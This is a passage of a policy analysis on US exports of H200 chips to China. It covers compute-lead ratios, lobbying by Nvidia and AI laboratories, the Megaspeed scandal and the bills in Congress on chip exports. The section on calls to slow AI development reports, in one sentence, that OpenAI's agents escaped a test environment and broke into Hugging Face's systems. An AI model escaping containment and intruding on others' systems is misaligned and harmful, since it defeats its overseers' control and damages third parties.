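McGuire's estimate of a million H200s assumes that all 2 million went to American buyers. The rule also covers older chips, including the H100, and CNAS thinks the total could reach 2.3 million H200-equivalents if Commerce licensed all of them. CNAS considers this unlikely because the tariff applies only to the H200 and the MI325X.

The approvals add up to almost exactly CNAS's estimate of the cap, but the mix of chips does not fit that estimate. Mathur's list includes about 225,000 AMD chips for ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi. If these were MI325Xs, that is more than five times the number allowed under CNAS's estimate of AMD's US sales. AMD may have sold more chips in America than CNAS thought, or Commerce may have treated the licences as upper limits that buyers would not reach. Commerce could also have exceeded the cap. CNAS describes the rule as a statement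 of current policy that the administration can change or exceed whenever it likes.

### What full use would do to the lead

At the end of 2025, the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents and China had about 2 million, including smuggled chips. If China had received all 890,000 chips at once, the US lead would have fallen from 7:1 to just under 5:1. That is well below the 8:1 or 9:1 that Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend, and about half the ratio Moolenaar wants.

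Both countries' totals are changing, though, so the table also includes two estimates for the end of 2026. Both estimates assume that American compute triples in a year, which is roughly its historical rate according to CNAS.

| Assumption about the two totals | No sales | 890,000 chips sold | 2.3 million chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, chips counted by country | 7 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
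| End of 2025, chips counted by owner | 14 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| End of 2026, China adds only the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expects it to make | 17.6 to 1 | 12.8 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| End of 2026, China's total also triples | 7 to 1 | 6.1 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |

The estimates assume that the chips sold to China are extra. If American companies would otherwise have bought them, the ratio in the first row falls to 4.5 to 1. The last row is probably closer to the truth than the one above it, because Epoch AI's count by country was still about 7 to 1 in October 2026.

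On the third row's assumptions, the lead would grow even if China bought every chip the cap allowed, but by less than it would without the sales. A supporter of the sales can therefore use these numbers to say that America is pulling further ahead, while a critic can use them to say that the administration gave away more than a quarter of the lead it would otherwise have had.

The published estimates sound more dramatic because they mostly compare the chips with one year of Chinese production instead of with everything China already has. CNAS says the cap is more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026. McGuire estimates that a million H200s would raise the compute China installs that year by 250%, and the Institute for Progress says a million would be about four times Chinese output. They disagree mainly about how much China can make. If Huawei produces 880,000 H100-equivalents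 in 2026, as Epoch AI forecasts, the cap would only match Huawei's output. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* says China's "total processing power" would rise by more than 250% from its projected 2026 baseline, which is easy to misread as growth in China's total stock. Adding 890,000 chips to a stock of 2 million would increase it by only about 45%.

The cap would have made a real difference if Chinese companies had been free to buy. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much, depending on how many chips China wanted and the numerical precision used to measure Blackwell chips.

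### The case for selling

Trump said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and "benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The benefit to taxpayers would be small. IAPS calculates that the fee, about $7,500 a chip, could raise at most $6.75 billion, or 0.13% of a year's federal tax revenue.

Officials put more weight on the quality of the chips. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration argues the chips are generations behind the latest technology. Phillips-Robins and Tan see this as a return to the sliding scale that the Biden administration abandoned in 2022. They add that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still run on H200s, so old chips can do current work if there are enough of them.

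The strategic argument for selling Nvidia chips to China is that Chinese laboratories would then have less reason to buy Huawei's chips or write software for them, so Nvidia would keep the income and Huawei would improve more slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

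This argument depends on Huawei losing customers to Nvidia, and for now it may not lose many. CNAS thinks a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is limiting Chinese production. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, H200s add to China's compute without reducing Huawei's sales. Even on very generous assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei will produce only about 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027. The case for selling would be stronger if Chinese memory makers caught up, because Huawei would then have chips to spare and would need buyers for them.

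### The case against

McGuire considers the rule incoherent. He argues that it would block most sales if Commerce applied it strictly and give no protection if applied loosely. For example, it is hard to see how Nvidia could honestly certify that an H200 sold to Alibaba would not delay an American order. The H200 shares factory capacity with Nvidia's better chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said that this capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had sold its whole output through 2026.

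Military use would be even harder to prevent. An official told a House committee that Commerce would approve no chips for a military end user, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). But the likely buyers rent out computing power, and the rule relies on them to keep the Chinese armed forces off their machines. CNAS cites research which found that nearly three-quarters of companies that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms reporting no state ownership. IAPS notes that H200s have no kill switch, and that a buyer with hundreds of thousands of them may not care about losing its next licence.

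McGuire worries most that the H200 rule, which lets China buy up to half as many of the chips as America has bought, could be extended to later chips as they age. He calculates that under the same formula Commerce could approve 2.5 million of Nvidia's GB300s in 2027, raising the compute that China installs that year by more than 1,000%. This possibility makes sense of most of the critics' alarm. American growth could offset a single sale of 890,000 chips, but applying the formula to each older generation would permanently reduce the lead.

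### Why the chips did not move

Beijing did most of the blocking. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary" but never published a ban. CNAS suggests that the ambiguity gave Beijing something to bargain with before Trump's visit in the spring and protected Huawei's sales in the meantime. Morales reports in *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* that some chips were stuck at the border and that buyers considered turning to smugglers.

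Chinese companies did want the chips and had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. The applications to ship 3.4 million AI chips also suggest that sellers expected strong demand. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* describes a "buy" camp in China, which argues that the country's AI will fall behind without the best available processors. The government has so far given more weight to self-reliance. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), an August market analysis, expected domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market that year and still rated H200 deliveries "highly uncertain".

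Washington offered the H200 partly to keep Huawei from having the Chinese market to itself, but Beijing gave Huawei the market anyway, which weakens that argument for selling the chip. Even before Commerce published its rule, David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, admitted that China was "rejecting" the chip and outsmarting Washington, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

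Nvidia said in November that it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", so it may have shipped a few after the May records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that there was a "paucity of orders".

### The turn of November 2026

By the autumn the administration was openly divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured looser controls, while Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted tighter ones. Bessent had pressed for months for action against Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries, but Trump's wish for good relations with Xi Jinping delayed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. Trump told reporters that there were "two different views" and that neither was wrong. One, he said, was that "you don't want to insult China".

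Bessent won on 16 November, amid a spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and hours before Trump left for Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. Its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) highlights this wording.

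The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. This rating multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the H200 15,840 points, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Voice of America puts it at roughly 330 of Nvidia's advanced chips, presumably newer ones. Chips already in place can also need a licence if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

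The effects came quickly. Samsung and TSMC, which the rule bars from making advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence, halted some shipments. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

The new rule could take more compute away from Chinese companies than the H200 licences offered them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud* estimates that they could be using from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real figure, but even the lowest estimate is three-quarters of the H200 cap. The usual ratios would not reflect the change, because counts by country or by owner leave rented computers out of China's total.

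The rule may not survive a lawsuit. The Commerce Department used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress for a law to cover the practice, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the department doubted its authority. The rule is also interim and open for comment until January 2027.

It left the H200 licences in place. After the trip, Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and credited Trump with a "very firm line", according to The Straits Times. Even the administration's hawks now defend a policy that lets China buy a chip Biden's rules had barred.

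### Did the talks with Xi touch compute?

No one has reported that Trump and Xi agreed to a smaller American lead in AI compute when they met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen during 2026. After the Washington summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither government explained what would count as an incident. None of the outcomes he describes concerns chips or data centres.

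The United States and China reached an unwritten understanding in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions. This limits how the two countries use AI, but not how much of it they build. Bessent had also planned to discuss testing standards and safety protocols with Vice Premier He Lifeng. American officials said beforehand that export controls were not up for negotiation.

In spring 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and its negotiators also insisted then, during trade talks with Beijing, that the restriction was not under discussion. In July it promised Nvidia the licences, while China was easing its limits on rare-earth minerals. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reported that Bessent then called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". So official denials are weak evidence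 about what the two sides discuss in private. The Chinese foreign ministry complained that the November rule broke understandings between the two countries, but apparently did not say which ones. Even so, if the administration had been about to trade chips for something, it would have had little reason to tighten the controls three days before the meeting.

### Narrowing the lead without saying so

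The administration described the US lead in terms of chip generations, so it never had to defend a smaller lead in total compute. The United States can stay two generations ahead of China at almost any ratio of total compute. The January rule refers to "technological superiority", but it also states that its conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", a standard that parity would meet.

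Licensing decisions are normally confidential, which also helped. For six months nobody outside the government could say how many chips Commerce had approved, and the number became a scandal only when a Republican chairman published it. A president who wanted to narrow the lead quietly would have to expect a committee chairman to publish such numbers again, and from January 2027 the chairmen will be Democrats.

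Selling chips to China narrows the lead only if China wants them, and no president can control that. If China refuses them, the only other way to narrow the lead is to hold back American companies, which needs Congress. Export licences are also easy to withdraw. One department's defeat in an internal argument was enough to cut off rented compute, and Beijing could reasonably conclude that the same might happen to the H200.

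Trump asked China for nothing in return for the H200 except the fee, at least in public. The Senate therefore had no agreement to approve. But the decision also left later presidents with less to trade. If Washington one day offers chips in exchange for inspections of Chinese data centres, the H200 will be a weak offer, because Beijing has already turned it down on easier terms.

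## What do chip makers and AI laboratories lobby for?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed to license H200 sales to China, according to Lau and colleagues. Chip makers earn more if they can sell to China, but American cloud companies and AI laboratories had reason to want the sales blocked, because they need the same chips and compete with the Chinese firms that would buy them. Executives on both sides say they want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about how.

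### The sellers

Huang met Trump and a group of Republican senators on 3 December 2025. He told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). But he also wanted to "offer the most competitive chips we can" in China, arguing that export restrictions had not slowed the country down and that Chinese buyers would refuse chips Nvidia had deliberately weakened.

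Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD both say tighter controls could speed up China's effort to build its own chip industry. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that month that her company already had licences for some AI chips and was prepared to pay the government 15% of the proceeds. Trump had announced this arrangement with both companies in August 2025.

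Nvidia now has more to lose from limits on Chinese companies renting its chips abroad than from limits on direct sales to China. It said in August 2026 that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero. In July, it had warned that a bill to regulate Chinese companies' use of rented Nvidia chips abroad could have "a material impact on our business" (The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*).

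### The buyers

American cloud companies have mixed interests. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would like to get scarce chips before Alibaba and Tencent, because they compete with those companies to rent out computing power. But they also run data centres around the world, so rules on tracking chips or checking customers could raise their costs.

Anthropic has argued for tight controls more openly than any other large laboratory. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that selling AI chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey (2026), in *Anthropic CEO*). In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic asked the government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese access to foreign data centres and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also asked for action against distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

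The paper suggested that these measures could extend the American lead in models from several months to 12 to 24 months. It argued that a compute lead reinforces itself, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models can then help build their successors.

Anthropic would gain commercially from these controls, but it has also given up some business. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are headquartered in a restricted country such as China. Because of cybersecurity concerns, the government later used export controls to stop the spread of Anthropic's own Fable model (Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*).

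### The trade associations

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has 80 member companies, including chip designers, cloud companies and leading AI laboratories. It cannot easily take a side on chip sales, so it concentrates on costs and certainty. Mike Flynn, its senior vice president, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that Congress should not write technical limits into law for years at a time. He wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to set the limits instead, with a 90% larger budget.

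In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) also opposed the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track the AI chips they export. He accepted that companies might have good commercial reasons to check where chips are, but thought a government mandate would make foreign customers fear American control, at a time when the European Union was already worried about a "kill switch" in American technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, says that compulsory tracking could be costly.

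ITI supports some restrictions on China. It wants allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, because foreign toolmakers can sell to Chinese factories that American toolmakers cannot supply. Matching the controls would slow China's chip industry and remove a disadvantage for ITI's members.

### What they spend

Companies have to report their spending on federal lobbying.

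| Company | First half of 2026 | July to September 2026 | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million | Export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act, children's online safety |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million | Cybersecurity tests, safety oversight, antitrust protection |
| Nvidia | more than $2.5 million | $2.15 million | Export controls, competition policy, quantum computing |

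The figures for the first half come from Fakti.bg and, for Nvidia, from Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the third-quarter figures. It also reports that the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted $7.5 million for the quarter, while the three filings add up to $5.79 million. Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the two laboratories, so the amounts are not strictly comparable.

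OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on lobbying in the third quarter, but older technology companies have spent as much for years. Microsoft has reported at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly reports more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

The filings also leave out much of how companies can gain influence. Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, more than five times its lobbying spending over the nine months shown in the table. Huang also had direct access to the president.

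### The GAIN AI Act

The 2025 fight in Congress over the GAIN AI Act set chip sellers' interests against those of buyers. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Before getting a licence to sell to China or about two dozen other "countries of concern", a chip maker would have had to certify that Americans had been offered the chips through a public notice, that no American orders for them were waiting, and that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog in the next 12 months.

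Suppose Nvidia had agreed to sell 100,000 chips to Alibaba. If Amazon had answered the notice and asked for 40,000, Nvidia could have sold Alibaba at most 60,000. If another American order for the same chip had been waiting, Nvidia could not have certified the sale at all. The act would have worked almost like a ban during a shortage, but during a glut, certification would have allowed China to buy as many chips as it wanted, regardless of the effect on the American compute lead.

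Members of both parties sponsored the act, and the Senate included it in the defence bill it passed in early October 2025. The House version did not include it. On 3 December, Bloomberg reported that negotiators from the two chambers planned to drop the language on chip sales, and called this a win for Nvidia's lobbying. That lobbying and the act's absence from the House bill probably mattered more than Huang's meeting with Trump, because the meeting took place on the day Bloomberg's report appeared. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a commentary published a year later, says the act vanished after the meeting.

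Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that the act would have weakened the companies that the American lead depends on. A Chinese buyer would be reluctant to negotiate seriously if an American company could take the chips at the last minute. The act's public notices would push down the price of American chips and reveal deals in progress to foreign competitors. A chip maker could avoid the notices by leaving China, but would give up a huge market to its rivals.

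The commentary also objects to the act's wording. The act defined a backlog by "commercially standard" delivery times, so an official with a stricter idea of what was standard might decide that a company promising cautious dates had a backlog. Problems at another company's factory could also cause a shortage that nobody expected but that looked foreseeable afterwards.

Its last argument is that American companies lacked electricity more than chips. Amazon's chief executive had said in October 2025 that "maybe the bottleneck is power", and Microsoft's finance chief had said something similar. If so, sales to China would have taken few chips from American buyers. But the act would also have done little harm, because companies without power for more chips would not have claimed the ones meant for Alibaba. The argument about competitors is also weaker while Huawei has few chips to spare.

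Amazon and Microsoft both give money to Brookings, which says donors do not influence its authors' conclusions. Both companies are large American chip buyers and would have benefited from the act, so their donations probably do not explain the commentary's position.

The H200 rule kept a version of the act's certification about American orders, but the administration can change that rule without Congress.

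### The Nvidia affair

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer, and American officials suspected it of helping restricted chips reach China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

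On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. It also reported that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang. He acknowledged an affair on 8 November, and Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. He resigned on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value over the next few days.

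The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors, who reinstated him by 23 November. That day the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them.

Huang answered questions from two House committees in private on 1 December and testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Senators asked about a November 2025 interview in which he said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Five months before that interview, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to. Huang said he could not recall when he had learned of this, and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips (Engadget's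 *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying to the public and to investors. He replied that his statements were truthful.

The table separates what Huang has admitted from what others allege. It draws on KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, and Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

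| Claim | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips to China | Huang said he believed this | The Straits Times |
| Megaspeed smuggled chips | Under investigation; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing | KIOS |
| Nvidia knowingly sold restricted chips to smugglers | Huang denies it; Nvidia has received subpoenas but is reportedly not a target | KIOS |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | American officials allege it, China denies it, and nobody has publicly proved it | Tom's Guide |
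| Trump wanted something for helping Huang | Huang said he did not believe so; Warren calls the affair a corruption scandal | The Straits Times |

Investigators are likely to look closely at the dates, because export law treats deliberately avoiding knowledge of a violation as knowing about it.

### What it did to Nvidia's influence

Nvidia has lost much of its influence in Congress but apparently little with President Trump, who still calls Huang a genius. In June 2026 Huang declined Warren's invitation to testify to the Banking Committee and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. Six months later he testified to the committee under oath. Republican leaders who had said little about the H200 sales now support new limits on chip exports.

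Some senators had distrusted Huang before the scandal. After the December 2025 meeting, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on chip sales to China. The scandal made such doubts easier to voice and damaged the company's lobbying in Washington, which had relied heavily on Huang's friendship with Trump.

Nvidia had begun to build a more conventional lobbying operation in August, when it registered a political action committee funded by its employees and hired a former Commerce Department official to run external affairs. After the scandal broke, it looked for Democratic lobbyists and created the post of chief compliance officer. It also began requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips, which will make it harder for the trade associations to argue that compulsory tracking is too burdensome.

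Huang repeated to House members on 1 December his main argument that keeping Nvidia out of China would protect Huawei in its home market. Nothing in the scandal refutes this, but a senator who wants to make the same case would now do better to cite someone else.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He worried that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. He also pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

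The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a plan in which each leading laboratory would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Some of this coordination might break antitrust law, and OpenAI has been lobbying for protection from that law when competitors share information.

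Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. The essay does not propose narrowing the compute gap with China. Common Dreams reported that he told CBS News the "toughest aspect of our situation" was what to do if China did not slow down too.

His two demands depend on each other. He hoped slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work. The current lead of several months would probably not cover even one year if China continued at full speed, though Kokotajlo expects slower American research to slow China too.

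Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether Amodei's industry should police itself. Karpf writes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared. A slowdown agreed among companies could protect whichever was ahead. Amodei's follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly answers this by proposing principles for legislation. But Beijing could make a similar complaint about a slowdown that kept China behind. Its commerce ministry had already accused the United States of "seeking to monopolize computing power".

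### Money in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of political committees spent well over $100 million on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wanted a single, light set of federal rules. It raised $125 million from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter oversight and raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). OpenAI and Anthropic stress that the groups are independent of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

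NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate is weak evidence that its spending helped them win.

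In their most expensive fight, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Public First spent $15 million to support him, and he lost the Democratic primary. But OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped his plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

These contests were about who should regulate AI and how strictly, so they are little evidence of the winners' views on chip sales. Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects such as immigration and the economy that might not mention AI. When its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, explained its policy, he said that national rules should help America win the race against China (the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026)).

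The networks could still affect a compute agreement. Hunt pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which makes it much easier to block than to pass. A treaty would be even easier to block, because 34 senators can defeat one.

### Has any major company endorsed parity?

No major American AI or chip company appears to have endorsed compute parity. Anthropic comes closest to rejecting it outright. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. Anthropic warned in a 2026 paper that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to skimp on testing and governments would hesitate to regulate.

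This is a strong argument against an unregulated tie, but a weaker one against the tie in Plan A, where inspectors would check that neither side was racing ahead. Anthropic supports talks with China on AI safety but thinks they will go best while the United States has a large lead. It therefore treats the lead as bargaining power, while Plan A's supporters would give up much of it to get an agreement.

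Nvidia's position allows for a smaller American lead, as long as American customers get more chips and get them first. Huang has not asked for parity, which would contradict his promise that American companies would get "the most." ITI wants the United States to maintain and expand its lead.

The companies would probably split differently over each kind of agreement. A freeze on compute would hurt Nvidia most, because it depends on selling new chips. Cloud companies would stop growing, but they could earn more from the chips they already owned, which would become scarcer. A ceiling on training runs would let Nvidia keep selling chips for running models, while the leading laboratories would lose part of their advantage over smaller ones. Amodei's proposed limits on the pace of progress suggest that Anthropic might accept such a ceiling if China could not use it to catch up.

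An exchange of chips for inspections would suit Nvidia best. Anthropic would probably oppose it, and American cloud companies might too if it diverted chips from their own orders. A year ago, Nvidia would have been a powerful ally for a president who wanted this exchange, but since the Megaspeed affair, its support could lose him votes in the Senate.

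## How firm is the consensus in Congress on denying China chips?

Members of both parties in Congress agree that China should not get the best American AI chips. But Republican leaders avoided confronting Donald Trump over this until November 2026, and in early December he could still license sales without asking Congress.

Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, put the shared goal into a resolution on American AI "primacy". Capping both countries' compute at the same level would contradict the resolution, though freezing the present ratio might not. But the resolution only expresses an opinion and would not stop any chip sales, so the bills that would change the law are a better test of how firm the consensus is.

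| Bill | What it would do | Clearest vote so far | Could a president still license chips for China without a new vote of Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban the strongest chips and make Commerce justify sales of weaker ones | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42 to 2, January 2026 | Only the weaker ones, after strict certifications |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track advanced chips | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42 to 0, March 2026 | Yes |
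| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop supplying China with chipmaking tools | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 36 to 8, April 2026 | Yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce control rented computing power | Passed by the House, January 2026 | Yes |

### What AI OVERWATCH would ban

The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict a president most. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, soon after Trump agreed to the H200 sales. It would cover any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's weaker H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

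Mast offered a later version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026) sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, the rating the Commerce Department already uses. Commerce would have to refuse every licence for a chip rated 21,000 points or more. The H200 has 15,840 points, so Commerce could still license it. For chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, the ban starts at 4,800 points, so Nvidia could not sell China a new chip even a third as powerful as the H200, which Trump has allowed. Commerce also could not apply the H200 formula to better chips as they age, which was McGuire's main worry.

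For the H200 and other chips below the ban, Commerce would have to send two congressional committees a copy of each proposed licence and wait 30 days, or 60 in midsummer. It would also have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, even indirectly. That would be hard to certify for Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu because they are on the Pentagon's list.

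Commerce would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the American advantage in "total nationally-installed processing power capacity". A strict reading would rule out almost any sale. If Alibaba had received the 75,000 chips that Commerce approved for it, the American lead at the end of 2025 would have fallen from 7 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1. An official who wanted to approve the sale could argue that American companies would add far more chips over the same period. But even this looser reading is stricter than Commerce's own January rule, which would still be met if China had as much compute as the United States.

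The bill would also cancel all existing licences for Chinese companies to buy these chips, including those for the H200. Commerce could not issue new ones until it sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". In it, Commerce would have to say, among other things, whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips.

In return, large American cloud companies could ship chips to their own data centres in most other countries without a licence, provided they met security standards, kept most of their computing power in the United States and were no more than 10% Chinese-owned.

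### The congressional veto

Under the House version, Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution during the 30-day wait. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, points out that arms sales have gone through the same kind of review since 1976.

That precedent also shows how weak this power is, because the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the Senate's version of AI OVERWATCH in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has the same bans and certifications, but it requires only a 30-day wait and does not include the joint resolution.

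The review would still make it hard to narrow the lead quietly. Both committees would learn the buyer's identity and the number of chips one month before Commerce approved the licence, instead of months afterwards.

The outright ban is much stronger than the veto, but the June text let Commerce weaken it. Two years after sending Congress its strategy, Commerce could change the performance thresholds if it found no harm to national security and a committee of government agencies agreed by majority vote. In November, according to Lau and colleagues, lawmakers circulated a revised version that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. If the final law took away Commerce's power to change the thresholds, selling those chips to China would be illegal unless Congress changed the law.

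Under the revised bill, a president who wanted to trade Nvidia's best chips for inspections of Chinese data centres would first need Congress to change the law. The four bills would prevent a president from narrowing America's lead by raising China's total compute. They would not prevent a president from narrowing it by lowering America's total, because none of them sets a minimum ratio between the two or would stop American companies from building less.

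### Trackers, tools and rented chips

Cotton's Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to carry a location-tracking mechanism. Exporters would also have to tell the government if someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The bill is aimed at smuggling and would not forbid any sale that Commerce had licensed.

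The MATCH Act deals with the machines China needs to make its own chips. It would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, home to ASML and Tokyo Electron, to restrict both sales and maintenance of these machines, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If an ally did not adopt matching controls, Washington would apply American export rules to that country's toolmakers.

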